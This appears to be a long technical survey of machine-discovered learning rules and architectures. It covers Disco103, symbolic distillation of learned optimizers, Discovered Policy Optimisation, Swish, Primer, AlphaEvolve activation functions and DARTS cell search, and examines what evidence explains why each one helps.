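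This is much stronger evidence that the auxiliary losses matter than a correlation would be, but it doesn't show why they matter. Training the predictions may help the agent's network pick out useful features of the larger picture, which would also improve the policy. Or the rule may need meaningful predictions as inputs. Without the auxiliary losses, the agents still produce the 600 numbers but no longer train them, so the rule has to work with numbers unlike any it was given during the search. Giving the predictions a separate network would help distinguish these explanations. If the agents still learned well, better shared features could not be the reason.

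The larger grid has four times as many cells, and it also delays the reward because the ball takes about twice as long to fall. A grid that is taller but no wider would help to show whether the delay is responsible. The runs also stopped after 174,000 steps, so the agents without auxiliary losses may just learn more slowly.

### A memory for the size of rewards

Disco103 also keeps a memory throughout an agent's training, in the state of a recurrent network. Luo tested what this memory does by resetting it to zero after every update. With the usual rewards in Catch, agents learned equally well with or without the memory. When Luo divided all rewards by 1,000, agents with the memory still scored 0.83, but those without it scored close to zero. Agents with the memory could learn from rewards between a thousandth and a thousand times the usual size, while those without it needed rewards of at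 least the usual size.

To find out whether the memory holds information about the size of rewards, Luo transplanted it. New agents, learning from rewards a thousandth of the usual size, received the memory from an earlier agent or a random one. Some kept it fixed, and others let it change as usual:

| Source of the memory | Kept fixed | Free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with equally small rewards | 0.93 | 0.90 |
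| Agent with rewards a million times larger | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Random numbers | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Ordinary agents in the same experiment scored 0.68. A fixed memory from the wrong scale did much more harm than random numbers, which carry no information. The most natural explanation is that the rule uses its memory to adjust to the size of the rewards it receives. Luo could not find which directions within the memory carry this information, because all eight comparisons in an exploratory test were inconclusive.

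The explanation also doesn't fit every game equally well. In a simplified version of Breakout, agents without the memory coped with every reward size Luo tried, from a hundredth to a hundred times the usual. In simplified Freeway, they failed even with the usual rewards, earning about a ninetieth as much as agents with the memory, so the memory must do something there besides adjusting to unusual rewards. Luo also tried full Atari Pong, but none of the 30 runs learned to play it, so the evidence about the memory comes only from small games.

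### Predicting where Disco103 will do well

A machine-found rule can easily get credit for an advantage that has another cause. When Luo reversed the controls in Catch, Disco103 scored an average of 0.56 over the rest of training, while DQN scored 0.05. Both methods learn partly from stored experience, but DQN's store held 100,000 steps, enough to keep everything from before the change. With a store of about 29,000 steps, DQN scored 0.66, and when Luo emptied the store as the controls changed, it scored 0.88. DQN's slow recovery came mostly from training on old games in which the controls worked the other way.

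In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared Disco103 with DQN on six tasks that people had designed, using small networks and short training runs. Disco103 had the higher average score on two of them, Qbert and Seaquest, though the difference on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. On Breakout, Disco103 scored 1.6 and DQN scored 9.2. The search that found Disco103 had used Atari games, including Breakout, but the agents in that search processed images with much larger networks, while Gaspard's agents received the 128 bytes of the game's memory.

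Gaspard's learning rate of 0.01 may also have held Disco103 back. In a long test on a 24×24 version of Catch, Luo found that agents trained with Disco103 reached a higher final score at 0.0003, though they took almost four times as long to approach it. An engineer using Disco103 on a new task would still have to try several learning rates, as with an optimizer that people designed.

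## Can an opaque learned rule be turned into a formula?

Nobody has reduced Disco103 to a formula, but researchers have done so for several smaller neural rules. In the best case, a two-line formula trains agents as well as the network it replaced and shows people what the network had learned to do. Automatic searches for such formulas have had mixed results. Even when a search succeeds, the formula it finds can reproduce most of a network's outputs without describing how the network works.

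### Fitting a formula to a network

Symbolic distillation means fitting a formula to the inputs and outputs of a rule learned by a neural network. Researchers run the network on thousands of inputs and record its outputs. An evolutionary search then proposes formulas and scores each one by how far its outputs are from the recorded ones. Longer formulas usually fit better, but they are harder to read and may fit quirks of the sample. The search therefore returns formulas of several lengths, and the researchers choose one. Finally, they run the formula in place of the network to see whether it works as well.

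Fitting a formula to a learned rule takes far less compute than evolving a rule directly, as the search for Lion did, because scoring a candidate formula takes a little arithmetic instead of a training run. The method comes from physics, where Miles Cranmer and colleagues used it in 2020 to extract equations for physical systems from neural networks.

### Formulas for learned optimizers

In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied the method to learned optimizers. They usually let the search use the last 20 values of each input. The search could combine functions including square roots, exponentials and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

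The first tests of the search used optimizers whose formulas people already know. R² measures how well a formula fits, and is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average output. The search recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a coefficient of 0.6, the weights on past gradients should be 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, and the search found 0.6, 0.35 and 0.22. The search did worse on Adam, where the best formula had an R² of 0.89 and contained arcsinh terms that Adam doesn't have. On two other tasks, the formulas for a version of Adam had an R² of only 0.25 and 0.31. People can write Adam in three lines, so a poor fit doesn't show that a rule is complicated.

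For one learned optimizer that receives only gradients, the search found this change in the weight:

0.013·e^(−0.835·asinh(t)) · (erfc(sinh(g₀) + Σ cᵢ·tanh(gᵢ)) − 1)

Here t is the training step, gᵢ is the gradient from i steps ago, and the sum runs over the last 20 gradients. Zheng and colleagues recognized familiar parts in the formula. The weighted sum acts like momentum. The value of erfc minus 1 always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the size of a step. The first factor is a learning rate that shrinks over time. For large t, it falls to about a seventh of its value whenever t grows tenfold.

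Their best learned optimizer received gradients already scaled in an Adam-like way. Its formula was simpler, a weighted sum of recent inputs with each one capped by a tanh. A small network trained on handwritten digits with this formula reached a final loss of 0.09, against 0.08 with the original optimizer, and repeated runs varied by more than that difference. The formula for an optimizer that received raw gradients did worse, with a loss of 0.33 against 0.19 for the optimizer itself.

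The formula also needs much less memory than the network, so Zheng and colleagues could use it to train a large image classifier, ResNet-50. With constants taken from a network trained on a small mathematical problem, the classifier reached 91.3% accuracy. After they retuned the constants on the classifier, it reached 95.4%, about the same as with the best settings they list for ordinary gradient descent. The retuned formula is a useful optimizer, but its constants no longer describe the network it came from.

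A longer formula is not always better. Zheng and colleagues scored each formula's complexity by its operations and inputs. Formulas with complexity scores of 10 and 100 gave accuracies of 93.5% and 95.4%, but one with a score of 200 gave 12.0%, barely better than guessing among the ten classes.

### From a network to two lines

People can also do the distillation by hand. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) started from PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. PPO calculates r, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It also estimates the action's advantage A, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected. Training maximises r·A minus a penalty that discourages large changes to the policy. In PPO, the penalty cancels the incentive to raise a good action's r above 1 + ε or to lower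 a bad action's r below 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant such as 0.2.

Lu and colleagues replaced this penalty with a small neural network that started close to PPO's penalty, and trained it with evolution strategies on one task, a simulated four-legged robot. They called the result Learned Policy Optimisation. To find out what the trained network did, they plotted how strongly it pushed r up or down for each combination of r and A.

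Lu and colleagues saw two behaviours that PPO lacks. If an action looks bad and its probability has already fallen a long way, the network pushes the probability back up. They call this rollback, after a human-designed method that does something similar. If an action looks good, the network weakens its push gradually instead of stopping at 1 + ε, and it almost ignores the most extreme advantages, which may come from errors in the value estimates. They call this cautious optimism.

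They then wrote a penalty with both behaviours and named the method Discovered Policy Optimisation:

for A ≥ 0: ReLU((r − 1)A − α·tanh((r − 1)A/α)), with α = 2

for A < 0: ReLU(A·log r − β·tanh(A·log r/β)), with β = 0.6

Differentiating r·A minus the penalty gives the push on r, which is positive when training raises the action's probability:

| Advantage A | Ratio r | PPO, ε = 0.2 | Discovered Policy Optimisation |
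|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.20 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

The last row shows rollback. The second and third rows show cautious optimism, because once r reaches 2, an advantage of 3 produces a weaker push than an advantage of 1. Lu and colleagues had seen the network's curves cross in the same way.

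The formula matched the network's performance on a range of simulated robots, and both beat PPO on most of them, although the search had used only one robot. Lu and colleagues judged the match by these scores and the shape of the plots, and gave no figure for how far the formula's outputs are from the network's. They describe the network as turning back at roughly 1 − ε, but the formula's turning point depends on the advantage. It is about 0.56 for an advantage of −1 and 0.70 for −2. They also left out some sharp spikes in the network's push near r = 1, because adding them to the formula didn't improve the results.

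Lu and colleagues attribute the gain over PPO to exploration. Both behaviours keep probability spread over more actions, and agents trained with the network or the formula had higher entropy than agents trained with PPO. But the higher entropy could be a side effect. One could test this by adding an ordinary reward for entropy to PPO until its agents explore just as much. If PPO then performs as well, exploration is probably the reason for the gain.

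Lu and colleagues restricted the search to penalties that are never negative and whose value and slope are both zero at r = 1. In an idealized form of training, any such penalty provably leads to steady improvement towards the best policy. PPO's penalty also meets these conditions, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer the new one.

### Too many inputs

The penalty depends on only two quantities, r and A, so people can plot it in full. Goldie and colleagues tested how well automatic distillation works on larger rules. They compared neural rules with formulas distilled from them, with copies distilled into other networks, and with new rules written by a language model.

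Formulas distilled from penalties like the one in Learned Policy Optimisation trained agents about as well as the original networks. Those distilled from an optimizer with eight inputs did much worse, and one produced invalid numbers on new tasks. Symbolic distillation failed completely on OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning with 20 inputs. One formula for OPEN changes every weight by −0.00041, plus random noise. It uses a running average of the gradient only to adjust the size of the noise, so the gradient doesn't steer the weights toward lower loss. Goldie and colleagues report that the search tended to settle on nearly constant formulas because it couldn't handle so many inputs.

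They didn't try symbolic distillation on rules with a memory, where a window of 20 steps would have turned 19 inputs into 380 variables. Yet Zheng and colleagues had distilled a rule with a memory and three inputs, using up to 20 past values of each. Their rule was probably easier because its formula treats the inputs separately and adds the results. The difficulty seems to depend on how the inputs interact as well as on how many there are.

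Even a successful formula can be hard to read. The software can select formulas that balance accuracy against simplicity, but Goldie and colleagues used the most accurate formula because it consistently trained better agents. They note that these formulas contain many constants, which can obscure what a rule does. For instance, one penalty divides by |(−0.80)²|/|0.50|, which equals 1.28. The same penalty doesn't depend on the advantage A when A is between 0 and about 2.3 and r is above 0.47, but a reader has to work this out because the formula's appearance doesn't suggest it.

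Goldie and colleagues rated the language model's rules as the easiest to interpret, since the model explains each proposal in words. These rules also did best on new tasks in some comparisons, though the model failed on the version of OPEN without a memory. But the language model was not asked to imitate the networks, so its rules don't help anyone understand what the networks learned. Goldie and colleagues trained each neural rule only once because of the cost, so some comparisons might come out differently with another training run.

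### Does a good fit reveal the rule?

More than one formula can fit the same network. Zheng and colleagues distilled one learned optimizer twice, with and without hyperbolic functions such as tanh among the building blocks. The two formulas had R² values of 0.54 and 0.53, so each leaves almost half of the variation in the outputs unexplained. One uses gradients from up to four steps ago and the other from up to seven, so their fit isn't enough to determine how far back the optimizer's memory reaches.

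The sample of inputs can also hide differences between formulas. At 0.1, both tanh and arcsinh are within 0.4% of the straight line y = x. At 10, the line gives 10, arcsinh gives about 3 and tanh gives about 1. If nearly all the recorded gradients are small, the search has little evidence for choosing among the three, even though the choice matters most for huge gradients. Zheng and colleagues recorded inputs from real training runs, which contain few rare events. Goldie and colleagues generated artificial inputs to get more variety, but fitting inputs that never occur in practice may make a formula less accurate on those that do.

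Small errors in an optimizer's formula can also grow, because each update changes the weights and therefore the next gradient. A slightly wrong formula can lead training into states that the network would have avoided, so it is worth running the formula in place of the network as well as checking its fit. But equal performance is weak evidence that the two rules are the same, since quite different optimizers can train a model equally well.

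Two formulas for penalties evolved on the same robot task can give very different values. For an action with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, the penalty is 0.01 in Discovered Policy Optimisation and 0.74 in the formula that Goldie and colleagues distilled. Goldie and colleagues had trained their own network, so each formula may accurately describe the network it came from. If so, two searches for the same kind of rule found different rules, and an explanation of one needn't apply to the other.

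A short, accurate formula may also contain numbers that nobody can explain. Lu and colleagues chose α = 2 and β = 0.6 because these values reproduce what they saw in the plots. People know what each constant does, but nobody has derived either value from a principle.

### Looking inside the network

Two papers from 2026 extract algorithms from the internal workings of networks. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang from the scheduler and Adam studies) introduces a transformer designed to be easy to take apart. Its attention layers can only copy numbers from one position to another, and each small calculating unit usually receives two numbers. During training, the choices of which number to copy or use gradually become all-or-nothing.

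After training, the researchers test whether each attention unit follows a simple pattern, such as always copying the previous number. They fit a separate formula to each calculating unit, then join the pieces into a program. For a network trained to report whether two bits differ, the program simplified to x + y − 2xy, which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. The researchers had left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, so this success rate is weak evidence about harder problems.

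One of their experiments shows what outputs alone can't reveal. In a task based on a spring, the network usually computed each position y from the two before it and the current input x:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When the researchers blocked access to those two positions, the network found another rule:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so the two always produce the same answers from the same starting values. Researchers can tell which rule a network uses by examining the connections inside it, but not from its inputs and outputs, however many they collect.

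Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a very small but otherwise ordinary transformer to compute the zeta map, which turns one Dyck path into another. A Dyck path is a sequence of equally many up and down steps that never goes below its starting height. Mathematicians already knew several ways to compute the map. The researchers trained the transformer on paths with 13 up steps and looked at which input steps it used as it wrote each answer. It started with the highest steps and then tended to move to lower ones, and it took almost no information directly from the up steps.

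They tested this by blocking the output half of the network from using the up steps, which hardly reduced its accuracy. They could also read the height of each step from the network's internal numbers with 84% accuracy. These findings led them to a new algorithm, which starts at the highest peaks and works down one level at a time, reading the steps on each level from right to left. For the path up, up, down, down, it first reads the peak, which is the second up step, then the first down step and the first up step, and finally the last down step. The result is up, down, up, down.

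Huang and colleagues proved that this algorithm computes the zeta map for paths of every length, apart from a convention about the direction of reading. The proof doesn't cover the network itself, which they think follows only a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm. They also think that networks trained from other random starting weights may have found different methods.

Blocking a connection is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence about how a network works than a good fit does. But both papers used tasks with known correct answers, so the researchers could check an extracted algorithm without relying on the network. A learned optimizer has no correct answer to compare with. Learned Policy Optimisation would be a sensible place to try these methods, since its network has a single layer of 128 units and people already have a formula for what it seems to do. Researchers could look for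 the units responsible for rollback, disable them, and check whether the network stops pushing the probability of unlikely actions back up but keeps its cautious optimism.

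## Why do machine-found activation functions and transformer changes help?

An activation function is a single curve, so people can plot a machine-found one in full without distilling it first. Searches have also changed larger parts of the transformer. Researchers can often show which part of such a change helps, but they have tested few of their explanations for why it helps, and several of those explanations come from studies of similar designs.

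### Swish

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built candidate activation functions from small units. A unit passes the input x through two functions of one variable, such as x², sin x or βx, where training can adjust β, and then combines the results, for example by adding them or taking the larger. The researchers listed 25 functions of one variable and 10 ways to combine them, so a single unit allows 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 combinations. They tried every candidate in search spaces this small. Chains of several units allow around a trillion combinations, so for these the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network that proposed candidates. They scored each candidate by training a 20-layer image classifier with it.

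Simple functions did best. The one that the researchers chose to study, which they named Swish, is

x·σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Since σ rises from 0 to 1, Swish is close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs. With β = 1, an input of 5 gives 4.97 and an input of −5 gives −0.03. In between, the curve dips to a minimum of about −0.28 at x ≈ −1.28, where x(1 − σ(x)) = −1 and the slope is therefore zero. To the left of the minimum, it rises back towards zero. A larger β makes the dip narrower and shallower, and with β = 0 Swish is the straight line x/2.

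The search space made Swish easy to find, because σ(x₁)·x₂ was one of the ten ways to combine two results. People had already found the version with β = 1. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits it to Elfwing and colleagues, who proposed it for reinforcement learning, and *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2018) cites a use from 2016. The search added the adjustable β, which didn't help on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Three networks reached 94.7%, 95.5% and 94.8% with β fixed at 1, and 94.5%, 95.5% and 94.8% with β adjustable.

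### Does the dip matter?

Ramachandran and colleagues thought that the dip was important because many of the inputs to Swish in a trained network lie between −5 and 0. This shows that the network uses that part of the curve, but not that the dip improves accuracy. Some of their own results suggest otherwise. These are accuracies on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes:

| Function | Has a dip | ResNet-164 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
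|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 74.2% | 77.8% | 83.7% |
| Swish | yes | 75.1% | 78.0% | 83.9% |
| Softplus, log(1 + eˣ) | no | 76.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| max(x, σ(x)) | no | 74.8% | 78.6% | 84.2% |
| ELU, eˣ − 1 below zero and x above | no | 75.0% | 76.0% | 80.6% |

Softplus and max(x, σ(x)), another function from the search, each beat Swish on two of the three networks. But across a wider range of tasks, Swish beat ReLU on all nine models and Softplus on six. So the dip might help on some tasks, but it isn't needed for most of the gain on these photographs.

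Hayou and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on untrained networks. They consider a very wide network with random weights and calculate how similar its internal values are for two different inputs after l layers. If the correlation c between these values reaches 1, the differences between the inputs have been lost, which makes the network hard to train. Small random weights make c approach 1 exponentially fast, while large ones make even nearly identical inputs produce very different values. Information about the inputs survives through the most layers at the boundary between these two cases, called the edge of chaos.

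Even on this boundary, deep networks gradually lose the difference between inputs. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) proves that this difference, 1 − c, shrinks with depth l in proportion to 1/l² for ReLU, but only in proportion to 1/l for smooth functions such as Swish. Going from 10 layers to 100 therefore cuts the difference by a factor of about 100 with ReLU and about 10 with Swish.

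A smooth function without a dip should keep Swish's advantage over ReLU if smoothness is responsible, and lose it if the dip is. If smoothness is responsible, the advantage should also grow with depth. Hayou and colleagues compared networks of different depths on handwritten digits. Swish beat ReLU by 0.45 percentage points with 5 layers, 0.58 with 30 and 5.69 with 40. The deeper networks were also wider, but the jump at 40 layers is what we would expect if ReLU loses information faster.

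The theory is less successful with the networks in the table, which have shortcuts between layers and use batch normalization. The 100-layer DenseNet gained no more from Swish than the 28-layer Wide ResNet did. ELU is smooth enough for the theory, yet it did 3.1 points worse than ReLU on the DenseNet. Researchers could test the dip's effect directly by holding Swish's output at −0.28 for every input below −1.28. Swish's slope is already zero there, so the new curve would have no kink, and any loss of accuracy would have to come from removing the rise on the left.

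### The two changes in Primer

A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, it multiplies each token's numbers by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values, so each token receives most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match its query. The feed-forward layers described earlier then process each token separately.

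*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a better transformer among programs made of basic operations such as addition, sine and matrix multiplication. Mutations could alter any line, including those that make up attention. The search started from copies of the ordinary transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length became unstable within five minutes of training. It tried about 25,000 candidates, gave each the same maximum computing time, and scored them by how well they predicted text. A change could therefore slow down each training step and still score well if the model learned enough from each one.

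The winning program, also called Primer, contained many changes, some useful and others ineffective or harmful. It multiplied certain internal numbers by −1.12, which made no meaningful difference, and derived queries from keys, which generally made models worse.

One of Primer's changes is an intron, meaning that it has no effect on what the program computes. To normalize a layer's numbers, the ordinary transformer subtracts their mean μ and divides by the square root of the average of (x − μ)². Primer averages x(x − μ) instead. The two averages are always equal, because the differences x − μ add up to zero. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3. The squares are 4, 1 and 9, the products are −2, −2 and 18, and both sets add up to 14. So and colleagues describe the change as a modified normalization that is "not always effective". If the two versions gave different results in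 training, rounding or chance was probably responsible.

Two changes helped reliably in ablations in two codebases. The first squares the output of ReLU in the feed-forward layer, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −3 still gives 0. The second adds a short convolution after the query, key and value projections. For example, each number in a token's key becomes a sum, with learned weights, of that number and the corresponding numbers in the keys of the two tokens before it.

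These two changes account for nearly all of Primer's advantage. On the task used in the search, Primer reached the ordinary transformer's final quality with 2.12 times less computing. A transformer with only the two changes needed 2.34 times less, and one with only the convolution needed 1.76 times less. On another type of chip, the factors were 2.13 for Primer and 2.03 for the two-change version. The advantage also held for a language model with 1.9 billion weights, where Primer (without the harmful change to the queries) matched an ordinary transformer after a third of the training.

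### Explanations borrowed from similar designs

The ablations show that both changes matter, but not why. David So and colleagues suggest that squared ReLU works for the same reason as a gated feed-forward layer, such as the SwiGLU layer described earlier. A gate with ReLU computes u·max(v, 0), where u and v come from multiplying the input by two different matrices. If the matrices are the same, u = v and the result is max(u, 0)², so squared ReLU is a gated layer with one matrix fewer.

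The algebra is certain, but it doesn't show that the two layers help for the same reason. For instance, Lyu and colleagues' theory of why gates speed up training assumes two separate matrices. Someone would have to repeat their analysis with a single matrix and then check whether squared ReLU reduces interference between unrelated examples as a gate does.

The comparison does suggest that squared ReLU should perform about as well as a gated layer, and a recent test supports this. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in models with the same number of weights. Average accuracy on 12 language tests was 0.5 percentage points higher with squared ReLU at 1.2 billion weights and 0.9 points higher at 3 billion. The 0.5-point difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of changes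 they were testing, and they trained only one model with squared ReLU at each size.

Another proposed explanation is sparsity, which means that many of the layer's outputs are exactly zero. A computer can skip multiplications by zero, which is a good reason to prefer squared ReLU to Swish when running a model. But sparsity is a poor explanation of why squared ReLU learns better than plain ReLU, because squaring doesn't change which outputs are zero. It could explain the difference only if training with squared ReLU made more of the inputs negative, which one could check by counting the zeros in both trained models.

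For the short convolution, the most detailed explanation comes from work on induction heads, the parts of attention layers that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains "Dr" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Dr" and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. This requires the key at "Okafor" to carry information about the previous token. An ordinary transformer uses one attention layer to move that information and a later one to use it. A convolution on the keys moves it within the same layer that uses it, so a single layer is enough.

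Olsson and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 by designing a change that blended each token's key with the previous token's key. Models with one attention layer could then form induction heads, and larger models formed them earlier in training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, from 2025, also mix neighbouring tokens. He added them at several places in a transformer, including after the query, key and value projections, and found they improved reasoning on synthetic tasks.

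Both studies changed the network and measured the effect, so they are good evidence that mixing neighbouring tokens can help. But they tested human designs, and the explanation of Primer's convolution is borrowed from them. It fits So and colleagues' finding that wider convolutions didn't help, since an induction head needs only the previous token. Researchers could test the explanation on Primer itself by removing the convolution from the queries, keys and values in turn. If induction heads are the main reason for the gain, removing it from the keys should do the most harm and make these heads form later.

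### Some effects disappear in other settings

Some improvements need no general explanation because they occur only in the setting where someone first measured them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* tested more than 40 changes in a single codebase and found that many didn't improve performance. According to Zhao and colleagues, only about five helped meaningfully. Swish, for example, beat ReLU in a translation transformer in 2017, but it did no better than the plain transformer when tested in that codebase.

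Partly to avoid this problem, So and colleagues tested Primer in three codebases. Their main results are for models that predict the next token. For models that fill in missing text, Primer's changes still beat the original transformer but only matched a version that already had SwiGLU and a newer normalization.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the transfer test with newer changes and larger models, using the same training recipe for each change. They tested 19 changes; their count of 20 methods includes the unchanged model. At 1.2 billion weights, six changes scored noticeably better than the unchanged model, six scored noticeably worse, and seven were within the range of random variation. Only two of the six improvements were still significant after correction for the number of tests. One of the two, a different arrangement of the normalization layers, made training collapse in all three attempts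 at 3 billion weights.

They conclude that most changes don't transfer, but their results for larger models are more encouraging. They trained models with seven of the promising changes to completion at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the unchanged model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, they trained the unchanged model only once at that size, so an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they are. A few more runs of the unchanged model would show how much of the improvement needs explaining.

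They also found a problem for any search that scores candidates by how well they predict text, as the Primer search did. Replacing the step that makes attention weights add up to 1 with a separate curve for each weight increased the prediction loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on the language tests by 16 points. A search that measured only the loss could have kept this change. So and colleagues also tested Primer on 27 language tasks. With a third of the training, it did better than the ordinary transformer on five, worse on one and about the same on the rest.

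### Ripples from AlphaEvolve

In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) searched for activation functions that help networks handle unfamiliar inputs. They used AlphaEvolve, starting from ReLU. Its language models can write any Python function, so nobody had to list the building blocks, though the researchers did limit how much arithmetic a function could use. They scored each function by training a tiny network with it on made-up problems, such as random polynomials, products of sines and equations from physics lectures, and then testing the network outside its training range. For example, the network might train on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and be tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1.

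Early in a typical run, AlphaEvolve produced Swish again. This isn't an independent discovery, since the language models have almost certainly seen Swish in their training data. Later candidates combined familiar curves with waves. Two of them build on GELU, a common activation function shaped much like Swish:

GELUSine: GELU(x) + 0.1·sin x

GELU-Sinc: GELU(x)·(1 + sin(πx)/(2πx))

Later still, the functions began to use statistics of the whole batch of data, and many became long and hard to follow. They scored very well on the made-up problems but poorly on real images. One of the simpler functions of this kind, called Turbulent, shows the problem:

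| Function | Loss on made-up problems | Algorithm tasks | Molecules | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.093 | 0.862 | 0.756 | 73.5% |
| GELU | 0.079 | 0.874 | 0.758 | 74.5% |
| GELUSine | 0.055 | 0.867 | 0.765 | 74.5% |
| GELU-Sinc | 0.069 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 73.9% |
| Turbulent | 0.030 | 0.833 | 0.755 | 61.0% |

Lower is better in the first column of numbers and higher is better in the others. The algorithm tasks are the clearest test of how the networks handle unfamiliar inputs, because the networks trained on problems of size 16 or less and were tested on size 64. GELU-Sinc improved most on ReLU in these tasks, but GELU alone gave about half that improvement. GELUSine did worse than GELU. The scores have no reported spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

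Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that the waves let a network store information about familiar data and retrieve it on unfamiliar data, because a wave repeats. As evidence, they show that on the made-up problems, the inputs to the activation functions range from about −2 to 2, which they consider wide enough to use the waves. That range is too narrow for the explanation to work for GELUSine, whose wave repeats every 6.28 units and so doesn't complete one cycle within it. GELU-Sinc's wave repeats every 2 units, so the explanation remains possible for that function.

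The language model gave its own reasons for its proposals, because the prompt asked for a theoretical justification of each one. A comment in the code for GELU-Sinc describes the wave as confined to a region around zero, which is wrong for positive inputs. When x is large, GELU(x) is almost equal to x, so the added term is approximately x·sin(πx)/(2πx), or sin(πx)/(2π). This is a ripple with an amplitude of about 0.16 that does not shrink as x grows. Vitvitskyi and colleagues acknowledge that such comments can be questionable, but think they may still suggest hypotheses worth testing.

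GELU-Sinc may help simply because it is steeper near zero, where its slope is 0.75 instead of GELU's 0.5. The function GELU(x)·(1 + 0.5·e^(−x²)) has the same slope at zero but no repeating wave. If it did as well as GELU-Sinc on the algorithm tasks, the repetition would not be what helps, but the case for the wave would be stronger if it did no better than GELU.

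## What did architecture search actually select for?

Architecture search has more often decided how the parts of a network connect than found single parts, such as activation functions and short convolutions. The image classifiers it found were among the best of their time, but later studies traced much of their accuracy to a few features that people already used. Popular search methods also favoured networks that learn quickly early in training, which don't always end up the most accurate.

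### A small graph, copied many times

A network for classifying photographs may have dozens of layers, too many to design one by one. Cell-based search therefore designs only a cell, a small graph of operations, and people build the network by stacking copies of it. The best-known search space of this kind comes from *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018). Each cell has two inputs (the outputs of the two cells before it), four intermediate nodes, and an output that joins the nodes' results. For each intermediate node, the search picks two earlier nodes and an operation to apply to each, and the node adds up the results.

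There are seven operations. Four are convolutions, which compute each output number from a small patch of the image. Two are pooling operations, which take the average or maximum of a patch. The last is a skip connection, which copies its input unchanged.

The four nodes can pick their sources in 1, 3, 6 and 10 ways, which gives 180 combinations, and there are 7⁸ ways to assign operations to the eight connections. Together, that makes about a billion possible cells. The search also designs a second cell, the reduction cell, which shrinks the image at two points in the network, so there are about 10¹⁸ possible pairs.

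### One network that contains all the others

Early searches trained each candidate separately. One used the equivalent of 2,000 days on a single graphics chip, and another used 3,150. DARTS needs only a few days because it trains one large network that contains every candidate. Each connection applies all the operations at once and takes a weighted average of the results:

Σ pₒ·o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

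Each operation o has an adjustable number αₒ. For example, three operations with α = 1, 0 and 0 get 58%, 21% and 21% of the weight. A small change in α changes the output only slightly, so DARTS can improve α with gradients. It alternates between adjusting α to lower the loss on held-out images and adjusting the network's weights to lower the loss on training images. At the end, it keeps the two strongest connections into each node, with one operation on each, and people train the resulting network from scratch.

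This takes little compute because the candidates share weights, so none of them needs its own training run. Sharing weights also makes the scores rough. Before each change to α, DARTS takes a single gradient step on the weights as an approximation to training them fully, as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains. So α measures how useful an operation is in a partly trained mixture, which may differ from how useful it is in the finished network.

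### Wide, shallow cells learn faster

Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) compared the cells from five popular searches in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*. They define a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output. They define its width as the total width of the intermediate nodes that receive data directly from the cell's inputs. A node that gets only half of its data from those inputs counts for half its width.

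If every node has width c, the DARTS cell has a width of 3.5c and a depth of 3. The widest and shallowest possible cell of its size has a width of 4c and a depth of 2. Two other searches, NASNet and ENAS, found cells with one more node that are as wide and shallow as possible for their size, with a width of 5c and a depth of 2. The cell from another search, AmoebaNet, is less extreme, with a width of 4c and a depth of 4.

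To test whether this shape matters, Shu and colleagues rewired the cells at random while keeping their operations, then trained the networks on small photographs. The wider and shallower a cell was, the faster and more steadily it learned. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the narrower versions of the DARTS cell didn't learn at all. When they instead kept the connections and picked the operations at random, the networks learned about as fast as the originals.

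One study found that wide, shallow cells have a smoother loss and less noisy gradients. It also proved that if the nodes of a simplified cell without activation functions form a single chain, the limit on how quickly one matrix's gradient can change is multiplied by the largest stretch of each earlier matrix. Three earlier matrices that each stretch their input by a factor of up to 2 would raise the limit eightfold. The argument works only if most of the matrices stretch their input by a factor of more than 1, because otherwise the limit falls.

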